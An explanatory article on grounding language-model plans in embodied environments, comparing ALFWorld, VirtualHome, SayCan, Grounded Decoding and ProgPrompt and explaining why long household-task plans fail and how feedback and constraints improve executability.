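# Grounding language-model plans in what an environment allows: why long embodied tasks fail and how feedback corrects them

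## What does it mean to ground a plan in an environment?

Grounding a plan means tying its words to actions and objects that exist in the environment where the agent has to act. Since about 2022, researchers have used language models as planners for robots, simulated household agents and characters in games. The model takes in a request and produces, in words, the next thing to do, which the agent then has to carry out. A language model can write instructions for almost any household chore, but the agent can usually do far less. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) give the example of a kitchen robot asked to help with a spilled drink. A language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which sounds sensible but is useless if the room has no vacuum cleaner or the robot cannot operate one.

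### Affordances

The usual word for what an environment lets an agent do is *affordance*, a term coined by the American psychologist James J. Gibson. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal". For example, a level, flat, rigid surface of sufficient size affords sitting if it is also knee-high. Because knee height differs between a child and an adult, the same ledge can be a seat for one and not the other. Similarly, a person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube. Measuring the cube isn't enough to tell whether someone can grasp it, because that also depends on the hand. Gibson concluded that an affordance is a fact about both the environment and behaviour.

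Roboticists also treat affordances as dependent on the agent's body, but they put more emphasis on the current situation. A mug affords grasping to a robot with a suitable gripper, but not while the mug is behind a closed door or the gripper is full. For a planner, then, an affordance is an action that the environment currently makes possible for a particular agent.

Roboticists often quantify affordances. In Ahn and colleagues' SayCan system, the affordance of a skill is the probability p(c | s, ℓ), where s is the present state, ℓ is the name of the skill ("pick up the sponge") and c is the event that the skill succeeds. Reinforcement learning provides an estimate of this probability with almost no extra work. If training gives the robot a reward of 1 for completing the skill and 0 otherwise, the expected reward from state s is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p, where p is short for p(c | s, ℓ). A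 value function, the learned estimate of future reward, is therefore also an estimate of the chance of success, provided that training does not discount later rewards.

This number combines what the environment permits with how well the robot has been trained, which Gibson's cube example keeps separate. It is the chance that *this robot's trained behaviour* will work, so clumsy training lowers the affordance of a perfectly graspable mug. That is probably the right measure for choosing the next step, since a plan can't use a grasp that the robot nearly always fumbles. But you can't tell from a low score whether the problem is in the kitchen or in the training.

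### States, actions and the division of labour

The formal vocabulary for describing environments comes from the theory of sequential decisions. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. Its main parts are a set of states, a set of actions, a rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a rule for what the agent observes. The *state* is everything true of the environment at a given moment. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. Because that part is incomplete, the agent has to choose its next action based on the whole history of what it has seen and done.

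ALFWorld is a simulated household in which an agent reads descriptions and types commands. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe one state with four facts: the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed, and the microwave can be opened. An agent that has just walked up reads only that the microwave is closed, so the mug is part of the state but not part of the observation. The command "open microwave" changes the microwave from closed to open and leaves the other three facts unchanged.

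A *precondition* is a fact that must hold before an action can work, such as the door being open before the agent takes the mug out. A *skill* is a short behaviour that the agent can already perform and that the planner calls by name. A *goal* is a condition on the state, such as a hot mug being in a cabinet, and the *horizon* is the number of actions between the start and the goal. A long-horizon task takes many actions, and the later ones rely on the results of the earlier ones.

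Most systems split the work between a planner that works in text and a controller that moves the body. In BUTLER, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained in ALFWorld, a text agent reads the goal and the latest observation and writes a command such as "go to microwave 1". The controller looks up the microwave on a ready-made map of the room, computes the shortest path, and issues a series of forward moves and turns. A separate vision component turns the camera image into a sentence for the text agent. Grounding can fail in both directions, because a command may not match anything the controller can do and a sentence may misdescribe the room. Vision-language-action models divide the work less clearly, because they turn images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

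### A heated mug in a cabinet

One task in ALFWorld is to put a hot mug in a cabinet. The prompt printed in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten skills for this environment: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. Most need an object, and some need two, as in "heat [object] with [object]". Objects are numbered because a kitchen may have several cabinets.

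Suppose the mug is inside the closed microwave and the cabinet is shut. A person who has not looked might say, "Take the mug from the counter, microwave it for a minute, and put it in the cupboard." Anyone in the house could follow this plan. The table compares it with a sequence written in ALFWorld's commands. The preconditions in the middle column are based on common sense because Shridhar and colleagues give only examples of the simulator's rules.

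| Command | What must be true first | In the spoken plan |
|---|---|---|
| go to microwave 1 | nothing special | missing |
| open microwave 1 | the agent is at the microwave | missing |
| take mug 1 from microwave 1 | the door is open and the agent's hand is free | impossible as spoken: no mug is on the counter |
| heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | the agent has the mug and is at the microwave | misnamed: "microwave it" |
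| go to cabinet 1 | nothing special | missing |
| open cabinet 1 | the agent is at the cabinet | missing |
| put mug 1 in/on cabinet 1 | the cabinet is open and the agent has the mug | misnamed: "cupboard" |

Three spoken steps have become seven commands, and "for a minute" has been dropped because no command takes a duration. The count of seven assumes the agent already knows where the mug is. Otherwise, it may visit the counter and open several cabinets before checking the microwave. If it tries to take a mug that is not there, ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

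The faults in the plan require different information to repair. Anyone with a list of the environment's commands can correct a misnamed step without seeing the kitchen. Only an observation of this kitchen can reveal the wrong location, because "take the mug from the counter" could work in another kitchen. Repairing the missing steps takes both general knowledge and observation. A planner can learn once that it must walk to an object before using it, but whether it must also open the cabinet depends on whether the cabinet is already open.

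Unfamiliar wording alone once caused many failures. Shridhar and colleagues listed words that people used to describe tasks but that were missing from the training goals, including the verb "microwave" and the noun "cupboard". In their 2020 results, BUTLER completed 16% of heating tasks in rooms new to it when the goal came from a template, and 5% when a person had worded it. A current language model is unlikely to misunderstand "cupboard" in a request, but it still has to write "cabinet 1" in its commands.

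### What counts as one action

Researchers test planners in a handful of environments, and these disagree about how big an action is.

In VirtualHome, a household simulator, the agent runs a short program. Each line names one of 42 actions and the objects involved, so walking to the living room takes one line. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested early language models in VirtualHome and cited "microwave the chocolate milk" as a step with no corresponding line. Each ALFWorld command covers about as much activity as a line in VirtualHome.

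ALFRED, the visual simulation underlying ALFWorld, divides tasks into much smaller actions. The agent sees a room through its own camera and picks from 13 actions (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019). Five move it or turn its view, seven handle objects, and one ends the episode. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the image. The expert demonstrations average 50 actions, which group into about 7.5 sub-goals such as "go to the microwave" or "heat the potato". One ALFWorld command can therefore correspond to half a dozen or more ALFRED actions.

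*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 1,128 tasks in four environments for models that take in images as well as text, and it includes both low-level and high-level actions. It classes an action as low-level if a robot can execute it directly as a movement, and high-level if it breaks down into a sequence of such movements. In two of the environments the agent picks named skills, such as "find an apple". In the third it moves or turns by fixed amounts, and in the fourth it sets seven numbers that place, tilt, and open or close a robot's gripper.

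*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) presents 365 simulated kitchen tasks, of which 65 use one skill and 300 combine several. It measures a task's length in stages, each being one use of a skill such as pick-and-place or turning a knob. Within a stage, the robot receives a command of twelve numbers twenty times a second. Most of the human demonstrations last 10 to 60 seconds, or 200 to 1,200 commands.

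The heated-mug task needs yet another plan in this kitchen. The single-skill tasks include turning on the microwave, opening it, moving an object from the microwave to the counter, opening a cabinet, and moving an object from the counter to the cabinet. Since the mug is already inside the microwave and the door is shut, a sensible plan begins by pressing the start button, whereas the ALFWorld plan began by taking the mug out. None of the 65 tasks moves an object directly from the microwave to a cabinet, so a plan built from them would put the mug on the counter first.

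BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities, and Yang and colleagues class its actions as high-level. In Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them, the size of a language model's actions depends on the interface researchers give it. An action may be a key press or a call to a ready-made routine that finds and chops down a tree.

A plan's step count means little without knowing what counts as a step. An agent in ALFRED may not get across the kitchen in ten actions, while ten stages in RoboCasa365 probably involve a few thousand motor commands.

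### What a success rate measures

Published results also do not clearly distinguish four achievements: a plan that people judge correct, a plan the environment can execute, a skill that succeeds, and a task the agent completes.

Most human judges would be satisfied with the spoken plan for the mug, but it is not executable. Huang and colleagues count a plan as executable if the environment can parse every step and no step violates a precondition. They point out that it is just as easy to produce an executable plan that accomplishes nothing, such as one that sends the agent wandering around the house. Because a useless planner can score high on executability, they asked people to rate correctness separately.

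Neither measure covers physical execution. In ALFWorld's text mode, a valid "take mug 1" command always yields a mug, whereas a real gripper may knock the mug over. When Ahn and colleagues added drawer handling to their robot's skills, human raters approved its plans for all 21 requests, but the robot carried out only a third of them because its learned movements failed when it had to chain them.

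A skill's success rate can also be misleading, because it depends on where the test begins. To test single sub-goals in ALFRED, such as heating an object, Shridhar and colleagues had the simulator replay an expert's actions up to the start of the sub-goal, then handed control to their model. The model scored up to 89% at heating an object in unfamiliar rooms, on a measure that also penalises detours. When the same kind of model had to do whole tasks itself in unfamiliar rooms, no version completed more than 0.5% of them. People using the same controls completed 91%.

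Task completion is the strictest of the four, but it depends only on the end state. An agent that heats an egg several times, as the ALFRED model sometimes did, can still pass. Some papers also give partial credit. In the scheme ALFWorld adopted from ALFRED, the mug task has three conditions: some object is hot, a mug is in a cabinet, and a hot mug is in a cabinet. An agent that puts the mug away cold fails the task but scores one third, so reading that score as a completion rate would greatly overstate the agent's performance.

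The ALFRED figures are from 2019 and describe a small model that learned to act by imitating the demonstrations. By early 2025, Yang and colleagues had measured 64% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their own version of ALFRED. Much of that gain surely comes from better models. But the newer agent chose among skills like "find an apple", while the simulator handled the walking and the pixel-level details. An unknown part of the gain therefore comes from using larger actions.

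## Why are sensible plans often impossible to carry out?

In early 2022, Huang and colleagues asked several language models to plan household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator with 42 actions, without training the models for it. People rated the best of these plans about as highly as human-written ones, but the simulator could run fewer than one in twelve of them.

### The 2022 experiment

The tasks came from a collection of VirtualHome programs that crowd workers had written for 292 everyday activities, such as "Make popcorn" and "Throw away paper". Huang and colleagues set aside 88 for testing and drew examples from the other 204. A model received one worked example and the name of a new task, but no information about the home, and continued the text with numbered steps. Fixed templates converted between English and the simulator's format, so "walk to living room" became a line of a program.

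The researchers measured executability by trying to run each plan in seven simulated homes, and correctness by asking ten people whether the steps would complete the task. People said yes 77.86% of the time for plans from the largest version of GPT-3 and 70.05% of the time for human-written plans. But only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans ran.

The comparison with people is slightly biased in GPT-3's favor. The people who wrote plans used a graphical interface that offered only the simulator's own commands. All of their plans ran, but some lacked a step that VirtualHome can't express, whereas GPT-3 could write anything. The standard errors are also 5 to 6 points, so it's safer to say that raters found the two sets of plans about equally good.

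GPT-3's plans failed because their steps didn't match the commands that the VirtualHome simulator accepts. "I first walk to the bedroom" is clear to a person but doesn't fit the template "walk to [place]". "Open TV" uses a valid verb, but the command for a television is "switch on". Other steps named actions or objects that the simulator doesn't have. GPT-3's plan for washing dirty dishes was to walk to the kitchen, walk to the sink, wash the dishes, dry them and put them away, but VirtualHome has no command for drying. The human-written program for the same task has 26 lines, which turn on the tap, pour out dish soap, and scrub and rinse two plates one after the other.

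Even a perfectly worded plan can skip a precondition, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Human judges may not notice because they fill in the missing step themselves.

A plan fails if any one of its lines can't be executed, and GPT-3's plans averaged nearly ten lines. If lines failed independently, a plan of that length would run only about 8% of the time even if each line had a 77% chance of working. So although only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans could run, most of their lines may have met VirtualHome's requirements.

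### Translating each step into an allowed action

Huang and colleagues' remedy was to replace each step with the most similar action that the simulator accepts. They first listed every allowed combination of action and object, which came to 47,522. A second, much smaller language model then turned each of these into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. Planning a task goes as follows:

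1. Find the example task whose name is most similar to the new one, and put its program in the prompt. For "Apply lotion", this was "Shave".
2. Have GPT-3 write several candidate phrases for the next step only.
3. Compare each phrase's embedding with those of all the allowed actions, and give every action a score.
4. Add the highest-scoring action to the plan and to the prompt, in place of GPT-3's own wording.
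5. Repeat until more than half of the candidates are empty or the best score falls below a threshold.

The score of an allowed action a is

score(a) = max over â of [ cos(f(â), f(a)) + β · P(â) ]

Here â is a candidate phrase and f gives the embedding. The cosine is close to 1 when two phrases mean nearly the same thing. P(â) is the average log-probability that GPT-3 assigned to the words of the phrase, which is closer to zero for phrases that are more likely under the model. The weight β was 0.3.

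Suppose GPT-3 is planning an evening of television and offers two phrases for the next step, "open TV" with P = −0.5 and "turn on the TV" with P = −0.8. With invented similarities for two allowed actions, the scores are:

| Candidate phrase | "watch television" | "switch on television" |
|---|---|---|
| open TV | 0.68 − 0.15 = 0.53 | 0.66 − 0.15 = 0.51 |
| turn on the TV | 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46 | 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66 |

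"Switch on television" has the highest score, 0.66, even though it comes from the phrase to which GPT-3 assigned a lower probability. If GPT-3 had generated only "open TV", the method would have chosen "watch television", and the agent would have sat down in front of a television that was off. Sampling several phrases makes the method more likely to find a close match.

Translation raised the executability of GPT-3's plans from 7.79% to 73.05%. For Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on computer code, executability rose from 18.07% to 78.57%.

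Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. When they translated GPT-3's plan only after it was complete, executability was 40.10%, probably because later steps built on wording that the simulator couldn't use. With a fixed example in place of the most similar one, it was 60.82%. Without translation, it was 36.04%, still more than four times the original figure. The well-chosen example was the main part of the method left in that test, so GPT-3 seems to have picked up much of VirtualHome's vocabulary from seeing a relevant program. Training on the programs for the example tasks also raised the executability of a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 25.87% to 66.07%.

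Every line of a translated plan comes from the list of allowed actions, so wording can't explain the 27% of GPT-3's plans that still failed. Those failures must come mainly from unmet preconditions or from objects missing in a particular home. Translation can't catch either problem, because the list is the same whether the fridge is open or shut. Ahn and colleagues compared a version of this method with SayCan, whose affordance scores depend on the current state of the environment.

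### What translation cost

The translated plans ran more often, but their correctness, as judged by people, fell from 77.86% to 66.13% for GPT-3 and from 64.87% to 54.88% for Codex. The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so neither drop would be convincing alone, but the drops are similar in size and Huang and colleagues found specific errors behind them.

Compound instructions were one source of error. GPT-3 might write "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" as a single step, but no single VirtualHome action covers that. The method still has to return one action, so part of the meaning is lost.

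The other problem was that plans stopped too early. If nothing on the list was similar enough to the next phrase, the plan ended. The translated plan for making popcorn was only to walk to the microwave and open it, and the one for washing dishes was only to turn on the tap and pick up a plate.

Another problem is that GPT-3 was probably copying an example the method had retrieved for it. Among the sample plans, the translated plan for "Put on your shoes" is to find the shoes, turn to them, point at them and wash them. The plans for brushing teeth and picking up toys follow the same pattern, ending with a washed toothbrush and a washed toy.

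Part of the loss was unavoidable, since people restricted to the same commands scored only 70.05%. GPT-3's 66.13% after translation is respectable by comparison, so translation mostly removed the advantage it had gained by writing steps the simulator couldn't perform.

Copying also explains why GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote executable plans 39.40% of the time, five times as often as GPT-3. Most of those executable plans repeated the example in the prompt, which was a working program for a different task. They averaged about four lines, and people judged only 29.25% of GPT-2's plans correct.

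### How much of the problem remains

Researchers have since made the wording problem much easier by telling the model what it can do. In *On grounded planning for embodied tasks with language models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave models a table of the objects in the room, which significantly improved their plans. Some current systems go further, such as the ALFWorld prompt in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which lists every admissible action at each step so that the agent only has to choose one and copy it out.

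Matching words to commands then becomes routine, but it still takes extra language-model calls. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HaReCAP*, studied an agent that splits a task into smaller and smaller subtasks. When it reaches "pick up onion1 from board1", it calls the language model again to produce the exact command, "Pick up onion1 from board1 using robot1". In successful runs with Qwen3.5-27B, such calls made up 24% to 30% of all calls in the cooking simulator Robotouille and 46% in ALFWorld.

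Liu and colleagues replaced many of these calls with a lookup table. They collected pairs of subtasks and commands from successful runs and removed the object numbers, so that a rule about one onion applies to any onion. The system uses a rule only if it has worked in at least two tasks and picks out exactly one currently valid action. Otherwise, it calls the model as before. On tasks that the agent solved both with and without the table, this saved 15% to 20% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Overall success hardly changed, which suggests that a table can now handle much of what was so difficult for GPT-3 in 2022.

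Automatic repair can still go wrong in the same way as translation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an ALFWorld system that replaces any unusable output with a command from the current list. In one run, the agent was already at a garbage can. ALFWorld has no command for going to the agent's current location, so the repair rule substituted a different command and sent the agent on a detour.

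Badly formatted output is now mostly a weakness of small models. In the two-armed robot tasks of *ST-BiBench* (2026), it occurred only in smaller models, usually those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But there are exceptions. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) gives no ALFWorld scores for Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 under ReAct, a common method that alternates written reasoning with actions, because both models kept producing commands that ALFWorld didn't recognise. Gemini completed 92% of the simplest tasks under a different method, so the interface was probably at fault.

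### Recent rates of invalid actions

An environment can reject an action even when it is worded correctly. In an example from *RewardFlow* (2026), ALFWorld rejects "go to cabinet 1" when the agent is already standing there. Two studies measured how often ALFWorld rejects an agent's actions. *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, by trial and error. All the figures below are for rooms the agents had not seen before.

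| Agent | Rejected actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 16.7% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o with outlines from past successes | 26.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o with a rule checker | 13.0% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o with both | 11.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 100 training steps | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| The same, with a penalty for repeated observations | 18.1% | 52.3% |
| The same, with the penalty and full training | 2.7% | 94.5% |

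Wen and colleagues' rule checker is a set of short programs that test an action before the agent tries it. A language model writes these programs from earlier failures. Dupty and colleagues' penalty applies whenever an observation repeats an earlier one. Since ALFWorld returns the same message for every rejected command, the agent incurs the penalty for each rejection after its first.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters can learn one environment's preconditions almost completely. The remaining errors seem to depend on the state of the room. In familiar rooms, at least 98% of the fully trained agent's attempts to walk somewhere, take something or open something were valid, compared with 92% of its attempts to put something down. Putting something down requires holding the right object in the right place.

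The table also shows that fewer rejected actions don't always mean more completed tasks. Outlines from past successes made GPT-4o's actions invalid more often, but it finished more tasks. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, Wen and colleagues found that adding written rules to the prompt, on top of the checker, cut rejected actions from 11.00% to 4.66%, while success fell from 94% to 92%. They concluded that the strictest filter isn't the best one. That may be right, but the drop in success was only one task.

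Rates from other papers are harder to compare. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports a fall from 59.30% to 39.45% in ALFWorld, but its figures include valid but inefficient actions, such as looking around. For EmbodiedBench, *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) counts invalid calls to software tools, not actions the environment rejects. Invalid calls were a minor share of errors overall, though they reached 17.0% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in one of the household environments.

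### When the agent has no list to choose from

Agents do much worse when they have to work out for themselves which actions are possible. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, gave Qwen3.5 models camera images, a goal and brief error messages, but no list of admissible actions. Averaged over three model sizes, 39.8% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the model chose an action that the simulator couldn't carry out as intended. Some of these failures must be due to misread images, not just the missing list.

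Plans can also fail when the model has been told everything that is in the home. In *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote the whole plan at once from a full written description of a VirtualHome home and an indirect everyday request. It reached the goal in 45.5% of the tasks that specified only an end result. Success rose to 73.5% when GPT-5 instead listed the conditions to achieve and a fixed program added the walking, opening and picking up. This second set-up also removed irrelevant objects from the description and filled in goals that the model had missed, so the gain isn't all due to handling preconditions.

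A request may also depend on something that isn't in the environment. In the VirtualHome tests of *HEAL* (2025), one model turned on the shower when the scene had no washing machine. Of the models tested, only Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to write a plan when a required object was missing.

Albinhassan and colleagues also nearly removed the executability problem in one experiment. Qwen3.5-27B first built a symbolic description of the room from images, then wrote a plan from it. As it wrote, a formal model of the simulator's rules blocked any word that couldn't lead to a currently possible action. In VirtualHome, this raised success from 61.0% to 98.5%. The tasks were preparing food and putting things in a dishwasher, microwave or fridge. They were simpler than the 88 tasks from 2022, and no successful plan needed more than eight actions.

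In ALFWorld, where successful plans took up to 30 actions, the same restriction raised success only from 15.4% to 32.3%, even though nearly every step was now possible. Success reached 95.5% only when the system also searched ahead, comparing where different sequences of possible actions would lead.

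## How can a planner be held to actions that are possible now?

ALFWorld can list every command it would accept at a given moment. A robot in a real kitchen has no such list, so its designers need another way to tell which actions are possible. They have used learned estimates of whether a skill will succeed, tests written into a program, and explicit rules for what each action requires and changes.

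### Weighing usefulness by feasibility

SayCan (Ahn et al., 2022) scores each of the robot's skills by multiplying two probabilities, then runs the skill with the highest score. A language model estimates p(ℓ | i), the probability that the skill's name ℓ is a sensible next step for the instruction i. A value function estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the skill succeeds from the current state s.

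The product comes from splitting a probability into cases. A skill either succeeds or fails, so

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress | success) + P(failure) × P(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, which removes the last term. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i), the number from the language model. That leaves

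P(progress) ∝ p(c | s, ℓ) × p(ℓ | i)

The assumption about failure is fairly harmless, although a failed grasp can set the task back if it knocks the mug off the counter. The other assumption is shakier because a language model's probability for a phrase measures how likely the phrase is to come next in a text, which depends on wording as well as usefulness. The rule also scores only the next skill. It favors skills that make later ones easier only to the extent that the language model learned the usual order of such steps in training.

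The system runs in a loop:

1. Present the instruction to the language model as a user's question, followed by the start of a numbered answer from the robot.
2. Have the model score every skill name as the next item in that answer. It writes nothing freely, so it can't name a skill that the robot lacks.
3. Have the value function score every skill from the current camera image.
4. Multiply the scores and run the winning skill.
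5. Add the skill's name to the answer and repeat until "done" wins.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and asks for help, and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model | Value function | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.0275 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| go to the table | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

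The language model alone would have had the gripper reach for a sponge that isn't there, but SayCan has the robot look for one instead. On the next round, the answer already contains "find a sponge" and the camera shows one, so both scores for "pick up the sponge" should rise.

In the real system, controllers trained to imitate demonstrations succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning, but Ahn and colleagues took the value functions from reinforcement learning for both. When the robot used an imitation-trained controller, the score therefore estimated a different controller's chance of succeeding at the same skill.

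### What the value function added

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. A plan or run counted as a success if at least two of three judges approved it. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were right and the robot completed 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The system chose skills almost as well in the real kitchen, but the robot was worse at carrying them out, and its completion rate fell by 14 percentage points.

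The researchers also had the language model choose skills without the value function. These are the shares of correct plans in the mock kitchen for some of the groups of instructions:

| Instructions | Number | Language model alone | With value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on the robot's present state | 11 | 18% | 64% |
| Need a single skill | 15 | 73% | 100% |
| Worded by crowd workers | 15 | 67% | 87% |
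| Need many steps | 15 | 67% | 73% |
| All groups | 101 | 67% | 84% |

A robot might get an instruction from the top row, such as to put the Coke on the counter, when it is already partway through the job. If the gripper is holding the can, a plan that starts by finding the can is wrong, but a planner can't tell this from the instruction alone. In counts, the value function produced a net gain of 17 correct plans, including 5 of the 11 state-dependent ones but only 1 of the 15 long ones.

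Changing the language model produced the opposite pattern. With FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter model, the share of correct plans fell from 73% to 47% for long instructions but stayed at 64% for state-dependent ones. The groups are small, but together the two comparisons suggest that the value function helps pick a skill that suits the situation, while the language model mostly determines whether the whole series of skills is right.

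Most of the failed long plans stopped too early, for example after the robot had brought one object but not the second. A value function can't prevent this, because the language model may give its highest score to "done" even when fetching the second object is feasible. Across all instructions, Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions.

They also had the model write each step freely and then matched it to the most similar skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done in VirtualHome. This produced correct plans for 74% of instructions overall but only 36% of the state-dependent ones. Similar wording doesn't reliably indicate whether a skill fits the current state, such as what the gripper is holding.

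SayCan has no direct check on whether a skill worked. It adds "pick up the sponge" to the list of completed steps even if the gripper missed the sponge. The next camera image may lower the value of some skills, but the language model's prompt still lists the pickup as completed. Inner Monologue, a later system, adds reports of success and failure to the prompt.

### Choosing word by word

Scoring every skill takes more and more computation as the list grows. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills and used a subset of them. If a robot can put any of 20 objects on any other, that one verb accounts for 380 commands to score.

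In 2023, Huang, Xia and colleagues, in *Grounded Decoding*, moved the multiplication from whole skills to tokens. Their simplest version chooses, at each point in the command, the token that maximises

p_LLM(token | instruction, command so far) × p_G(command so far, with the token | state)

The second factor, p_G, is a *grounding function*, which scores how well the words fit the present scene. It has to work on unfinished commands. "Pick up" should score well if anything is within reach, and the score should fall only once the command names an object that isn't there.

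The justification uses Bayes' rule and assumes that, once the command is known, the state and the instruction carry no further information about each other, and that all commands are equally likely beforehand. The probability of a command given both the state and the instruction is then proportional to the product of its probabilities given each one. The second assumption is certainly false for a language model, which assigns much higher probability to some phrases than others, so the method will tend to favor common phrases.

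Choosing the best token each time can commit the planner to a bad command early on. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished commands and comparing them as they grow. Huang and colleagues compared both versions with an ungrounded language model:

| Test | No grounding | Best token each time | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and bowls, new tasks | 28% | 44% | 50% |
| Letters, new tasks | 19% | 37% | 41% |
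| Hardest mazes, over 100 moves | 54% | 78% | 88% |
| Packing boxes under safety rules and preferences | 11% | 79% | 78% |

The box-packing result applied the idea more broadly. One grounding function gave near-zero scores to commands that mentioned a knife or a red box, which stood for hazards, and another raised the scores of a user's preferred objects. Any function that can score a partial command can restrict the planner in this way.

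In a direct comparison, SayCan completed 64% of tasks and Grounded Decoding, a newer method, completed 60% with beam search, but SayCan used about 26 times as many tokens. Grounded Decoding was also tested on a real kitchen robot with requests that didn't name the object, such as "bring me the fruit". An object detector guided the language model in filling in the name, and SayCan's scoring then chose the skills. This raised the share of correct plans for such requests from 33% to 58%, with no change for requests that named the object.

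The weak point is the grounding function. Huang and colleagues needed a different one for each setting: the confidence of a pick-and-place network for the tabletop tasks, a value function for the maze and an off-the-shelf object detector for the kitchen. They left open whether a single general function is possible.

### Plans as programs

A list of skills can't easily express an instruction like "move right until you see the apple". *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had language models write Python programs that call a robot's perception and movement functions. The prompt shows which functions exist, gives a few example instructions with matching code, and ends with the new instruction.

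Given the instruction to move a Coke can a bit to the right, the generated program sends the gripper to the can repeatedly until the can is in it, closes the gripper, reads its position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and lets go. SayCan could do this only if someone had already trained a skill for moving things a bit to the right. If the program calls a function that doesn't exist, the system has the model write it. Writing missing functions this way raised the best model's score on 37 robot-programming problems from 81% to 95%.

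On a simulated table, with instructions and objects that the prompt hadn't covered, the programs completed 80% of multi-step tasks, compared with 64% for a language model that planned in ordinary sentences. They also completed 62% of tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, which the sentence planner couldn't attempt.

The program format restricts which functions the model can use. Before running a program, Liang and colleagues check it for a few risky Python features, but not for whether the robot can do what it describes. They assume every instruction is feasible. If the cabinet is shut, the robot will push the mug against the door unless the model happened to write a check for a closed door.

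Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022), in *ProgPrompt*, made such tests a standard part of the plan. Their prompt lists the available actions and the objects in the home, and its example programs check conditions before acting. A program in their style for the heated mug, which starts inside the closed microwave, might read:

```
def heat_mug_and_put_in_cabinet():
    # 1: heat the mug
    assert('close' to 'microwave')
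        else: find('microwave')
    assert('microwave' is 'closed')
        else: close('microwave')
    switchon('microwave')
    switchoff('microwave')
    # 2: put the mug in the cabinet
    open('microwave')
    grab('mug')
    find('cabinet')
    assert('cabinet' is 'opened')
        else: open('cabinet')
    putin('mug', 'cabinet')
```

Each "assert" line tests a condition, and the "else" line runs only if the test fails, so the plan opens a cabinet only if it is shut. Ordinary Python doesn't allow an "else" after an "assert", so a separate interpreter runs the plan. At each test, ProgPrompt looks up the object in VirtualHome's record of the current state and prompts the language model to judge whether the condition holds.

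If the mug in the example is on the counter, the microwave runs empty because no line of the program checks where the mug is. Singh and colleagues found this kind of gap in their own results. For instance, an agent might find an object in a cabinet but have no line in its program for opening the door.

The evaluation covered ten VirtualHome tasks, each run five times. The "executable" figure is the share of individual actions that worked, a more lenient measure than the share of whole plans that worked.

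| Prompt for GPT-3 | Tasks completed | Executable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Program with comments and tests | 34% | 84% |
| Program with comments only | 28% | 82% |
| Program with tests only | 30% | 65% |
| Program with neither | 18% | 68% |
| Embedding translation | 0% | 45% |

The tests helped less than one might expect. When the program included comments, the tests added six points, which is within the variation between runs. Much of the advantage over translation came from the bare program format, which lists the actions and objects available to the model.

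Heating a salmon in the microwave failed all five times, though 76% of the actions worked. Washing a plate also failed every time, even with 97% of the actions working. Strict scoring partly explains these failures. The researchers accepted only one final arrangement of the room, so leaving the hot salmon on the table instead of the countertop could count as a failure.

Singh and colleagues also used ProgPrompt on a real robot arm, but they left out the tests because they couldn't reliably track the state of the table. The arm still succeeded on nearly all of a few simple pick-and-place tasks, but the tests, which tie a plan to the present state, had worked only in a simulator that supplies the correct state.

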